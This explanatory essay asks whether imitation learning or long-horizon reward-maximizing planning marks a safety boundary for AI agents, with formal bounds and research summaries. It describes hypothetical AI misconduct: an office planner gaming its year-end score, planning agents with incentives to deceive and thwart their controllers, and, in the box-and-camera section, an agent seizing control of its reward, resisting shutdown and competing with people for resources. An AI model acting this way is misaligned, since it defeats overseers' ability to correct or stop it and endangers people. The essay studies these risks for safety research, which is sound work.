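# Imitation learning versus long-horizon planning as a safety boundary for AI agents

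## Imitators, planners and the line proposed between them

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a computer program to act. In imitation learning, the program learns to reproduce the recorded actions of a demonstrator, usually a person. In reinforcement learning (RL), the program tries actions without being shown the right ones and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Some researchers, including Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, think the choice between the two matters a great deal for safety. They argue that a program that imitates people stays roughly within what people do, while a program that maximizes reward over a long period has no such limit and might end up working against the people who run it. If they are right, developers and regulators could use this distinction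 as a safety boundary. But the AI agents of 2026 are trained in both ways, and it is far from obvious which side of the boundary they belong on.

### Two office agents

Suppose a company wants software to handle its invoices and suppliers. It could build an imitator, which learns from ten years of records of an experienced clerk's work and, at each step, does what it predicts the clerk would do next. Or it could build a planner, which chooses the actions it expects to maximize a score that the finance department computes every 31 December from the bills settled and the money saved.

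Suppose an invoice arrives for $400 more than the order. The imitator phones the supplier because the clerk it imitates nearly always did. The planner may also phone if that raises its score. But if the score counts cash in the bank at year end, the planner may instead leave the invoice unpaid until January. The clerk never did this, but the planner gives that fact no weight when it chooses. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means obtaining a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

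Both programs are policies, in the technical sense of a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the usual formal picture. An episode has H steps. At step h the policy observes a state, draws an action, collects a reward r_h and moves to a new state. The value of a policy π is its expected total reward,

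J(π) = E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H],

and RL looks for a policy with a high J. The imitation learner receives n recorded runs of the demonstrator's policy π*, with the states and actions but without the rewards. Its success is a matter of how small the shortfall J(π*) − J(π̂) is, where π̂ is the policy it has learned. Foster and colleagues emphasize that π* is arbitrary and need not be the best policy, or even a good one. A faithful imitation of a careless clerk is careless.

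The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, uses only recordings and trains the learner to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation. In other forms, the learner acts for itself and the demonstrator marks what he or she would have done in each situation that comes up. This extra work is meant to reduce drift, in which one mistake leads to others. If the office agent pays a bill twice, for example, it faces an angry supplier whom the clerk never had to face. The recordings are of little help there, so another mistake becomes more likely. In older analyses, the learner's shortfall could grow with the square of H. Foster and colleagues showed that much of this came from the choice of training loss. With the logarithmic loss, explained in the discussion of text prediction below, the number of recordings needed does not grow with H, provided that the total reward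 stays within a fixed range, the set of candidate policies is not too rich, and the demonstrator's own policy is among them. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies the case where the demonstrator's policy is not among the candidates, and proves a limit on how far any efficient algorithm can hold down the growth of errors. A neural network probably does not contain an exact copy of a human clerk's policy, so some drift over a long run of actions seems likely.

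### Two meanings of "horizon"

In these formulas, H is the number of steps, but in the safety debate "horizon" usually means how far ahead consequences still count when a program chooses an action or receives a reward for it. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* classifies planners by how far ahead they look. A myopic planner looks one step ahead, and a finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of stages ahead. An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead a finite number of stages that is not fixed in advance, as when a robot has to reach a place and does not consider what comes after. An infinite-horizon planner plans on going on forever. The planner in the office has a finite horizon that ends on 31 December. On 30 December it is nearly myopic, and it ignores how its choices will affect the company in March.

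A system can fit one of the two meanings without fitting the other. The imitator may work for months and take a hundred thousand steps without itself weighing any distant consequence, because its only task at each step is to match the clerk. An RL agent, meanwhile, need not have a long horizon. In an interview recorded in September 2024 for the Center for AI Policy's podcast, Cohen described one of his own designs, in which an RL agent works in a sealed room with one person and the episode ends before the door opens. Such an agent could understand the outside world well and still have no reason to affect it, because nothing that happens there can change its reward.

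### Text prediction as imitation

Language models are first trained to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In the scheme above, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and whoever wrote the text is the demonstrator. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* therefore treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. The training loss is logarithmic, meaning minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

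A base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, learns from millions of writers, whereas the office imitator had one clerk to copy. Those writers include experts and cranks, so the model has to infer from the text it is given which sort of person is writing. It can then enact a persona, a human-like character learned from text. Whether that persona is a careful clerk or a dishonest one depends on the preceding text.

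### Measuring the distance between two policies

Much of the later argument turns on how far a trained agent has moved from the people it started by imitating. The usual measure is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For a policy P and a reference policy Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln [P(a) / Q(a)],

with the sum running over the possible actions a. Put in words, it is the evidence an onlooker can expect to gather, while P is in fact acting, that P is acting and Q is not. The unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

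In a simplified case, the clerk and an agent can only query or pay the doubtful invoice. The clerk queries it 99 times in 100 and pays it once, while the agent does each half of the time. KL(agent‖clerk) is then 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. The measure is not symmetric, since KL(clerk‖agent) is only about 0.64 nats.

The direction of the KL divergence can matter enormously. Suppose that a clerk never pays a doubtful invoice, and that an imitator pays one in a hundred. KL(clerk‖imitator) is then only 0.01 nats, but KL(imitator‖clerk) is infinite, because the imitator sometimes does something the clerk never does. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar two-outcome example to show that the usual training objective controls the wrong direction for safety. Training on the logarithmic loss reduces KL(demonstrator‖imitator),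 and typically only that divergence can be expected to be small. Someone worried about things the demonstrator would never do needs KL(imitator‖demonstrator) to be small.

Developers who apply RL to a language model often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. In theoretical work this can take the form of a KL budget, a limit on the RL-trained policy's total KL divergence from a reference policy over a whole episode. An average of 0.02 nats per decision adds up to 10 nats over 500 decisions. A policy could use all 10 to guarantee a course of action that the reference policy had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of taking.

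### The long-term planning agent

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 5 April 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues call systems on the planning side of the boundary "long-term planning agents (LTPAs)". They argue that LTPAs in general, not just RL agents, have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, and they propose strict controls on building capable LTPAs. In the Center for AI Policy interview, the host, Jakub Kraus, read the definition to Cohen, who discussed it without amending it. An LTPA is an algorithm that is designed to make plans and favours one plan over another if it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". Cohen called long-horizon RL agents the central example in current research.

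The definition of a long-term planning agent (LTPA) depends on how a system selects its plans. A good imitation of a clerk will write sensible plans for the coming year, but it selects each plan because the clerk would have, not because of the results it expects. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice of the article from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes LTPAs more loosely, as systems capable of strategic thought and action over extended periods. That description loses the distinction, because a sufficiently good imitation of a strategic person would also meet it.

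Even the stricter wording leaves hard cases. It doesn't define a long horizon in days or years. It is also hard to apply to a model trained on a thousand annual plans by human clerks, each marked with the score it earned, and then asked for a plan marked with the highest score. The model was trained only to predict, but the request selects plans by how well they serve a year-end goal. Meeting the definition doesn't by itself imply harm. Cohen said in the interview that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but that he worries nobody knows how to make one.

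### How developers build a present-day agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts wrote from evidence published before December 2025, describes training in stages that overlap in practice. After preparing the data, the developer begins pre-training, which runs an immense collection of text, and often images and sound, through a network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. This produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For an office agent, these could be exemplary replies to suppliers and worked examples of disputed bills. Both stages train the model by imitation, but in fine-tuning the developer has some choice over whose work it imitates.

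RL then changes the training signal to a reward. In RL from human feedback, the reward comes from people's judgements of the model's outputs. In RL with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check on correctness, which suits mathematics and programming because answers are either right or wrong. An office version could reward the agent whenever the accounts balance at the end of the month. The reward would not depend on how they came to balance unless someone checked that too.

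Last, developers put the model inside a larger system. This system includes scaffolding, software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated calls or search so that it acts over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaffolding as allowing models to plan ahead and pursue goals. Scaffolding involves no training, and a developer can add it to a base model or to one that has had a great deal of RL.

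In 2024, Cohen called the finished product an "unholy hybrid". He said chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, and that their strength came from imitating human text. His claim about the source of their strength is now dated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (the fine-tuning and RL stages) and from extra computation at the time of use. Developers now also sell agents expressly for long work. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 for "sustained, long-horizon tasks", and the Hindustan Times (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*, quotes the company's chief AI architect as saying that it has run for days on hard engineering problems. "Long-horizon"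 here means that a task takes many steps, which doesn't establish how distant the consequences were that Google rewarded in training.

An agent of this kind is neither a pure imitator nor a pure planner. RL has made some actions more likely because they scored well, whether or not any person would have taken them. But its possible actions come largely from human writing, the reward for a task usually stops when the task does, and when it drafts a plan it may be doing what a person would do if asked for one. It can accurately be described as an imitator refined by RL or as an RL agent that started with imitated abilities, depending on whether one looks at where its abilities came from or at the last stages of its training. The definitions alone therefore cannot settle which side of the boundary it falls on.

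### Three claims that often run together

People who call imitation the safer side may mean any of several things. One is that an imitator will not be much better at anything than its demonstrators. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) treats this as the imitator's main drawback, since a program that mostly acts as its human mentor would is unlikely to outperform the mentor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) agrees about pure imitation but makes an exception for prediction. A model that predicts people could be asked about a person who does not yet exist, such as an accountant in 2040, and might produce better work than anyone in its data, though nothing beyond what some conceivable human could do.

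A different claim, about aims, is that an imitator will pursue only the sort of ends that people pursue, by the sort of means that people use, whatever its abilities. Cohen relies on this claim. In the interview, he granted that predicting a human essay extremely well may take more cognitive capacity than any human has, but he thought the imitator would waste that capacity on producing an ordinary essay. The claim about aims can therefore hold for the system's behaviour even if the claim about ability is false of its internal processing.

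The claim about safety goes further than either, and its strength depends on what "safe" means. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends a version limited to human extinction, which leaves room for a good deal of ordinary harm. If the experienced clerk was embezzling, a faithful imitator will embezzle too, even though it is no more capable than the clerk and has only human aims. Ten thousand copies of an honest imitator, working day and night, raise another difficulty, because no clerk has ever acted on that scale, even if a clerk might take each individual action.

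Three common practices test these claims. RL fine-tuning starts with an imitator and rewards it for results. Something other than resemblance to people then determines which actions become more likely, which raises the question of how much of the human limit remains. Scaffolding leaves the model's training unchanged but arranges its predictions into a process that searches, remembers and acts over many steps. That process may amount to a planner even if no single prediction does. The third practice is training on superhuman or machine-made demonstrations, including distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. This is still imitation, but it replaces the human demonstrator, on whom the whole case for a human limit depends.

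## The case that imitators are bounded by their data

In a November 2025 article in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of people would very likely neither take total control over humanity nor let it die out. They observe that no human has ever gained enough control to leave everyone else defenceless, and that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. A program that took control and let humanity die out would be an obviously terrible imitation of a person in both respects, and an advanced imitator should be good at imitating people.

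Training pushes in the same direction, because it raises the probability of what the person actually did and lowers the probability of everything else. Cohen and Hutter describe the target of training as indistinguishability from humans, which they regard as safe in itself. More data or a better learning algorithm brings the program closer to that target. They therefore place the burden of proof on anyone who expects catastrophe from an imitator, who would have to explain in detail how training a program to resemble people produces something so unlike them. Cohen and Hutter spend most of their article disputing six such explanations.

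The argument is informal and depends heavily on what counts as imitating people well. A program could match a clerk's decisions 9,999 times out of 10,000, which would make it an excellent imitation on average, and still wire the company's savings to a stranger the other time. To find out which harms close imitation rules out, one has to measure how close the imitation is and work out what follows from that.

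### From resemblance to the probability of events

Let K be the divergence KL(demonstrator‖imitator) over a whole run, comparing the complete records of situations and actions that the two would produce. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how far the probability of any event A can differ between them:

|P_imitator(A) − P_demonstrator(A)| ≤ √(K/2).

An event here is anything one could determine from the record, such as the payment of a forged invoice or the loss of a supplier. The inequality holds for all such events at once, so nobody has to list the dangerous ones in advance.

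K is a sum over the steps of the run. The probability of a complete record is a product of two kinds of factor, one for the choices of whoever is acting and one for the way the world responds. The world's factors are the same in both cases, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other, and the logarithm turns the rest into a sum:

K = Σ E[KL(π*(·|x_h) ‖ π̂(·|x_h))],

where x_h is the situation at step h, π* is the demonstrator's policy, π̂ is the imitator's, and E averages over the situations that arise when the demonstrator acts.

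If the divergence is 0.001 nats at each step, K is 0.1 after 100 steps, and the probability of any event can differ by at most 0.22 between the imitator and the demonstrator. This limit rises to 0.5 after 500 steps and 0.71 after 1,000. After 2,000 steps it reaches 1, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A sharper limit of 1 − e^(−K) holds for events that the demonstrator never causes, but it is still 0.86 after 2,000 steps.

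Actual gaps in behaviour can come close to these limits. Take again the clerk who never pays a doubtful invoice and the imitator that pays one in a hundred. The divergence is about 0.01 nats per invoice. Over 100 doubtful invoices, K comes to about 1, and Pinsker's inequality allows a gap of up to 0.71. The actual gap is 0.63, which is the imitator's chance of paying at least one of them, since the clerk never does. A long-running agent therefore needs to be a very close copy. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that the probability of every event stays within one percentage point over 100,000 decisions, the average divergence can be at most two billionths of a nat per decision.

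The bound has conditions. Invoices have to arrive much as they did for the clerk. If the company opens a branch in a country where the clerk never worked, a developer who estimates K from the old records will get the wrong value. The environment also has to respond to the imitator as it would to the clerk. A supplier who discovers that software reads the invoices may start sending ones designed to fool it, and the cancellation in the formula then fails. The imitator doesn't have to behave well after a mistake, because the average is over the demonstrator's own situations and the sum already counts the chance of making the mistake.

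K is also hard to measure in practice. The average logarithmic loss in training equals the KL divergence plus the demonstrator's own unpredictability, and a developer normally sees only the total. A loss of 0.301 nats might consist of 0.300 from a clerk's unpredictability and 0.001 from the imitator's errors. If the clerk's unpredictability actually contributes only 0.200, the imitator's errors contribute 0.101, and Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee after 20 steps.

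### Errors over long runs

Pinsker's inequality applies to a given K. It doesn't show how good an imitator becomes after seeing a certain number of recordings, and for years the theory on that question was discouraging. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell considered a learner that picks the wrong action with probability ε per step in the situations a demonstrator would meet. If each step can add at most one unit of loss, the total over H steps can be as high as about εH². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a learner that never recovers from its first error. It makes that error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and then loses all the H − t + 1 steps that remain. With ε at 0.001, it loses an average of 4.9 steps out of 100 but 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the loss.

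Most office mistakes are less drastic. If the program paid a bill twice, the clerk could usually get the money back by taking over right afterwards. Researchers call a task recoverable when the demonstrator, stepping in after any single wrong action, could still collect nearly the full reward. On such tasks, interactive training can reduce the growth from H² to H. The best-known method, DAgger, comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), by Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell. After each round of corrections from the demonstrator, the developer retrains the learner on all the examples so far. DAgger did better than earlier approaches on a kart-racing game with a human demonstrator and on *Super Mario Bros.* with a near-optimal planner as the demonstrator. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that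 in the worst case no interactive method beats plain behaviour cloning.

Foster and colleagues showed that plain behaviour cloning is better than its reputation. The older analysis scored each predicted action as right or wrong. Minimizing the logarithmic loss instead amounts to choosing the candidate policy that makes the recorded runs, taken whole, most probable. Suppose a developer has n recorded runs and N candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that never becomes infinite. With probability at least 1 − δ, this distance between the learner's runs and the demonstrator's is at most

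2 · ln(N/δ) / n.

The gap in the probability of any event is at most the square root of this figure, just as it is at most √(K/2) in Pinsker's inequality. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded runs and δ at 0.01, the gap is at most 0.06. The formula does not include H, so the limit is the same whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000.

This is consistent with the earlier sum, in which divergences add up step by step, because long recordings contain more decisions to learn from. If a single rule governs the demonstrator's choices throughout, 10,000 long runs identify that rule more precisely than 10,000 short ones, and the divergence per step falls as the number of steps rises. The advantage disappears if every step needs its own rule, because the number of candidates then grows rapidly with H.

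Foster and colleagues also proved a limit on lost reward, and the proof shows why mistakes need not compound. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they consider the chance that the learner disagrees with the demonstrator at least once in a run. The two take the same actions and meet the same situations until they first disagree, so this chance is the same in the learner's runs as in the demonstrator's. After a disagreement, the learner can lose at most the whole reward, R, so the shortfall is at most 8R · ln(2N/δ)/n.

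People are less consistent than that. A clerk may query a bill on Monday and pay a similar one on Friday. When every step can add a unit of reward, learning from such a demonstrator can take a number of recordings proportional to H². Foster and colleagues proved that in the worst case no method can avoid this, even if it consults the demonstrator during training. The number grows with the square of H because they require a shortfall of fixed size while the possible total reward grows with H. This result is less serious for safety than it sounds, because the limit on event probabilities also holds for inconsistent demonstrators and does not grow with H.

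The size of N is a more serious problem. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. If each setting counts as a candidate, ln N is about 11 billion, and the developer would need more than 20 billion recorded runs before the formula guaranteed anything. Finer measures of how rich a set of policies is can give much smaller figures, and Foster and colleagues work one out for simple linear policies. For large networks, the result is more useful as evidence that length need not be harmful in itself than as a source of numbers.

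Their experiments support this, with one exception. They trained an imitator to make a simulated stick figure walk, over runs of 50 to 500 steps, and found that its shortfall did not depend on the length. On the Atari game *Beamrider*, longer runs gave slightly better results. In a simple driving task, the shortfall grew a little with length. The exception was a language task, which is also the closest of the four to what language models do. A small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order, and it did clearly worse as the strings grew from 10 to 40 symbols. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complicated policy, and they found some support for this explanation in the size of the demonstrator's weights.

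In all four tasks the demonstrator was a neural network and the imitator had the same architecture, so the candidate policies were certain to include a copy of the demonstrator's, which is almost certainly not the case when the demonstrator is a human clerk. Suppose the best candidate disagrees with the clerk in a fraction ε of decisions. For the older right-or-wrong loss, Foster and colleagues' limit on the shortfall includes a term RHε, which grows with the length of the run and which no amount of data removes. They avoid the factor H for the logarithmic loss only by measuring the mismatch over entire runs, which will itself usually be larger when the runs are longer. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* adds that learners with unlimited computation could avoid this amplification of errors, so the limit it proves applies only to efficient algorithms.

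### An imitator that asks for help

The results so far concern runs that restart, so the learner gets many independent attempts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) points out that much real work can't be restarted. Crashes are tolerable for a driving program only if it gets a new car after each one. A sales representative who deals with clients by email can't restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation would capture everything that clients might want. The paper's imitator therefore learns on the job, and it hands the decision to the demonstrator when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do.

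The imitator begins with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each weighted by how plausible it is. Every time the demonstrator acts, models that gave the action a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. Then, for each possible action, it uses the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

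Suppose three models of the clerk remain. They assign probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 to paying a doubtful invoice, and 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 to querying it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, so it pays with probability 0.05 and queries with probability 0.80. It asks the clerk with the remaining probability of 0.15. Once the models agree, that remainder is zero and the imitator no longer asks.

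The design is safe because it takes the minimum. As long as the clerk's real policy is among the kept models, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own initiative than the clerk is to take it. When the imitator asks, the clerk decides. If θ is the probability of asking, the overall probability of an action is therefore at most 1 + θ times the clerk's probability, and an action the clerk would never take has a probability of zero. If the first model is the true one, the overall chance of paying is 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.0575, which is 1.15 times the clerk's.

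An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and perfectly useless, so Cohen and colleagues also had to prove that the asking dies down. Their first theorem limits the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over an endless run:

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the weight that the demonstrator's true policy had at the start. Since the sum is finite, asking has to become rare, but it need not stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for instance, the cubes would have a finite sum, and the imitator would still have asked about 200 times by step 10,000 and 2,000 times by step one million.

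A small α is safer, because the chance that the true policy ever drops out of the kept set is at most α/w. But the theorem's limit on requests for help grows with the cube of 1/α. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an invented travel agency whose demonstrator picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models and α set at 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and in 20 runs no client left. If the models began with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ requests. The method can therefore ask for help far less often than its guarantee allows, at least on a toy problem where the true model is among the candidates.

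Cohen and colleagues also bound KL(imitator‖demonstrator), the direction of divergence that matters more for safety, over a run of t steps. It grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the divergence per step shrinks towards zero. Their main result is that an event which is extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator. With two possible actions, a true policy that starts with half the total weight, α at 0.005 and a run of only 100 steps, the formula limits the event's probability under the imitator to below 1 only if its probability under the demonstrator is less than about 1 in 10⁹²⁰⁰. The theorem is interesting because it requires neither restarts nor a cap on how bad an outcome can be, but it would offer little practical assurance.

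Nobody can yet run this imitator on a serious task. Cohen and colleagues suggest using every program that runs in linear time as a candidate, with more weight on shorter programs. That makes the imitator computable in principle, but the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit of length, and the imitator has to compare their predictions at each step. The candidates must also include the true demonstrator, which the researchers concede is unrealistic in many settings. They give no general advice on estimating w, and without that estimate, α is guesswork. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the work, Cohen offered the imitator as a starting point for dealing with models that contain an inner planner with its own goals. If one plausible model has been corrupted by such a planner, its predictions should eventually differ from the others', and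 the imitator would then ask for help.

Engineers have built simpler systems on the same principle. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 design by Kunal Menda and others that defers to the demonstrator when several separately trained imitators disagree. Its developers found that this made the imitator more robust. Such a system lacks the guarantee, because the imitators could all make the same mistake, and the system would then not defer.

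### Copying a person's values

Cole Wyeth, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, defends imitation on different grounds. In his view, an AI system aligned with a particular person has to represent that person in enough detail to understand their values. It must also care about those values, meaning that its actions reliably serve them, and Wyeth thinks this is surprisingly hard to get exactly right. A faithful imitator doesn't need this caring as a separate step, because it contains a model of the person, and running that model pursues the person's values as the person would. He concludes that imitation is the easiest route to alignment, and that any other solution would more or less have to solve imitation along the way.

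Wyeth's essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* supports this with a thought experiment in which someone scans a human brain and runs a faster digital copy of it. Wyeth is confident that a typical copy would care at least a little about its original, and he thinks that for some people, though not all, the two could be almost perfectly aligned. He also suspects that it is very difficult to build an agent smarter than a person and aligned with them without building it around such a copy. A program that learns about someone by watching what they do would then be making the same scan more slowly.

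Wyeth claims in the essay that some safe method of imitation should exist, but he suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default. Predicting exactly how likely a person is to do each thing can be harder than behaving like that person, so training might favour a predictor that contains something cleverer than the person. To reduce this risk, he proposes giving the learner recordings of the person's brain activity, which would make prediction much easier, and using progressively older recordings as training continues. He insists on training from scratch so that the imitator doesn't start out much smarter than the person. He also expects a copy to drift from its original over time unless someone works to prevent it. Developers don't train base models this way, so his argument gives a reason to develop faithful imitation of individuals but lends little support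 to the language models that companies now sell.

### Rare disasters and unfamiliar situations

A limit on the difference between two probabilities is most useful for fairly common events. If the clerk upsets a supplier in one year out of ten and the margin is one percentage point, the imitator will do so in at most 11 years out of 100. But suppose the clerk has a one-in-a-million chance each year of making a payment that ruins the company. A margin of one percentage point corresponds to a K of 0.0002 nats for the whole year, which is a very close match. Even so, the limit from Pinsker's inequality on the imitator's chance of ruining the company is about 1 in 100. An exact calculation for an event this rare lowers the limit to about 1 in 5,000, still some 200 times the clerk's risk. To be 95 per cent confident by testing alone that the risk was no higher than 1 in 5,000, the company would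 have to watch about 15,000 simulated years without a disaster.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the rarest events deserve the most attention. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent should worry people much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1 per cent, because if a demonstrator almost never lets something happen, there may be a very good reason. The imitator that asks for help suits this concern better because its guarantee limits the ratio by which an event's probability can rise. Each step multiplies that probability by at most 1 + θ, where θ is the probability of asking for help at that step. If the asking probabilities add up to no more than 3 in every possible run, no event becomes more than about 20 times as likely, and the one-in-a-million disaster stays below 1 in 49,000. This guarantee also holds only while the clerk's true policy is among the models to which the imitator gives significant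 weight.

Situations that the demonstrator never meets have no weight in K, so an imitator could do anything in them without raising K. When the imitator's own mistake leads to such a situation, the low probability of the mistake still offers some protection. This supports Cohen and Hutter's argument, because a program trying to take over the world from an ordinary office would first have to do many things that no clerk does. There is no such protection when a change in the world puts the program in a new situation. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so no recording shows what a person would do if offered it. The program's behaviour in that situation would depend on how it generalizes from everything else it has learned about people, which a small K doesn't determine.

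## The case that reward-maximizing planners are not bounded

The guarantees for imitators all compare a program with its demonstrator, and a planner has no demonstrator. J(π), the expected total reward, doesn't measure whether anyone has ever acted as the policy does. The only limit on the planner is what works, which depends on the actions open to it, how suppliers and banks respond, and its skill at finding good combinations of actions.

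Such a limit can be tight when a program can only pay or query an invoice, since it has few ways to surprise anyone. But the limit loosens as the program gains more kinds of action and gets better at searching through them. Improving an imitator makes it act more like the clerk, whereas a better planner gets closer to the highest-scoring policy, which may look nothing like the clerk's.

### Human moves and winning moves in Go

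The board game Go allows an unusually clean comparison because developers have trained similar networks on both objectives. DeepMind's 2016 paper describes AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player in an even game. Its developers first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players. It picked the human's move 57 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for the best earlier program. The developers then trained a copy by RL in games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward only for the final result. The copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original.

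That copy had started out as an imitator, but AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, started from random play and learned from no human games. For comparison, the developers trained a network of the same design on human games. This network remained better at predicting professional moves, getting roughly 54 per cent right against the self-taught network's 49, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Much of its strength came from planning during play. A larger version had a rating of 5,185 when it looked ahead and 3,055 when it didn't, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

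Go is therefore good evidence that training on results can take a program beyond human ability and away from human habits. It is much weaker evidence about a program's aims, because AlphaGo Zero could only place stones and so could not plan to win by acting outside the game. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said that AlphaGo might not be a central example of RL, because it knows the rules from the start. He also does not expect a chess program to interfere with its own reward. His argument for danger concerns agents that have to learn how the world works while they act in it.

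### The box and the camera

Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne set out that argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They suppose that the designers have a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent learns how its actions affect the reward and picks those that should raise it over the long term. Because the box is always right, a badly chosen measure can't be the cause of any failure.

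The agent's experience fits two hypotheses about where the reward comes from. On one, which Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. On the other, the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the two, both models predict every past reward equally well. Bayes' rule makes the consequence exact:

P(camera | data) / P(box | data) = [P(camera) / P(box)] × [P(data | camera) / P(data | box)].

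The last fraction is 1, so even a billion ordinary observations leave the odds where they started.

The agent could test the hypotheses by having a sheet of paper with "1" written on it slid between the box and the camera. If the box displays 0.7 and the agent receives a reward of 1, the box model is false. From then on, as Cohen and Hutter explain in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the agent would concentrate on what the camera sees. It would improve the world only when that helped keep the number high.

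The best long-term plan is then to ensure that the camera sees a 1 forever. People might remove the paper or switch the agent off, and an asteroid might destroy the camera, so the agent always has some risk left to reduce. In the interview, Cohen imagined the agent raising the probability of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If failure would forfeit all of that reward, the improvement is worth about 0.9 years of full reward. To an agent with a one-year horizon, it is worth about 28 seconds. The long horizon therefore makes elaborate defences worthwhile. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would have to compete with a very capable agent for every joule of usable energy, and that the agent would win and leave none for human survival.

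### What the argument assumes

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen went through the six assumptions behind this conclusion. The first was that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another can do well only if it quickly works out what earns points in each. Cohen thinks much economically valuable work is similar.

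He also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Suppose an experiment would lose the agent one unit of reward, the camera model has a probability of 0.1, and control of the camera would add 0.3 to each later reward. The experiment then raises the agent's expected total reward if more than about 33 rewards remain. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in RL would probably produce agents that reason this way, but he doesn't think it is inevitable. He has designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible models predicts. If it considers enough models, one of them will predict a bad result for any radically new action, and the agent will avoid it.

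The most disputed assumption is that the agent does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the box model. If the camera model had a probability of one in a billion, the same experiment would be worthwhile only with more than three billion rewards remaining. A chess program probably has such a bias, because "winning earns reward" is far simpler than a hypothesis about Earth, a computer and the people who run it. But an agent whose job already requires it to understand cameras and computers needs little extra complexity to represent the camera model. One of the podcast's hosts suggested teaching the agent that blocked-camera rewards don't count. Cohen replied that if the designers press a button to mark a reward as invalid, a slightly longer hypothesis still fits, that reward is what the camera sees when nobody presses the button. But he thought adding more such complications might eventually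 produce a useful bias, and he wanted people to study this.

Next, the agent must be able to run the experiment without giving up much reward. A clever agent with many possible actions usually could, but a very short-sighted one could not, because any test would take up much of the time over which it counts reward. The agent must also be able to gain lasting control over its reward, which would involve power over anyone who might intervene. Cohen's design for an agent in a sealed room aims to prevent the agent from gaining that control.

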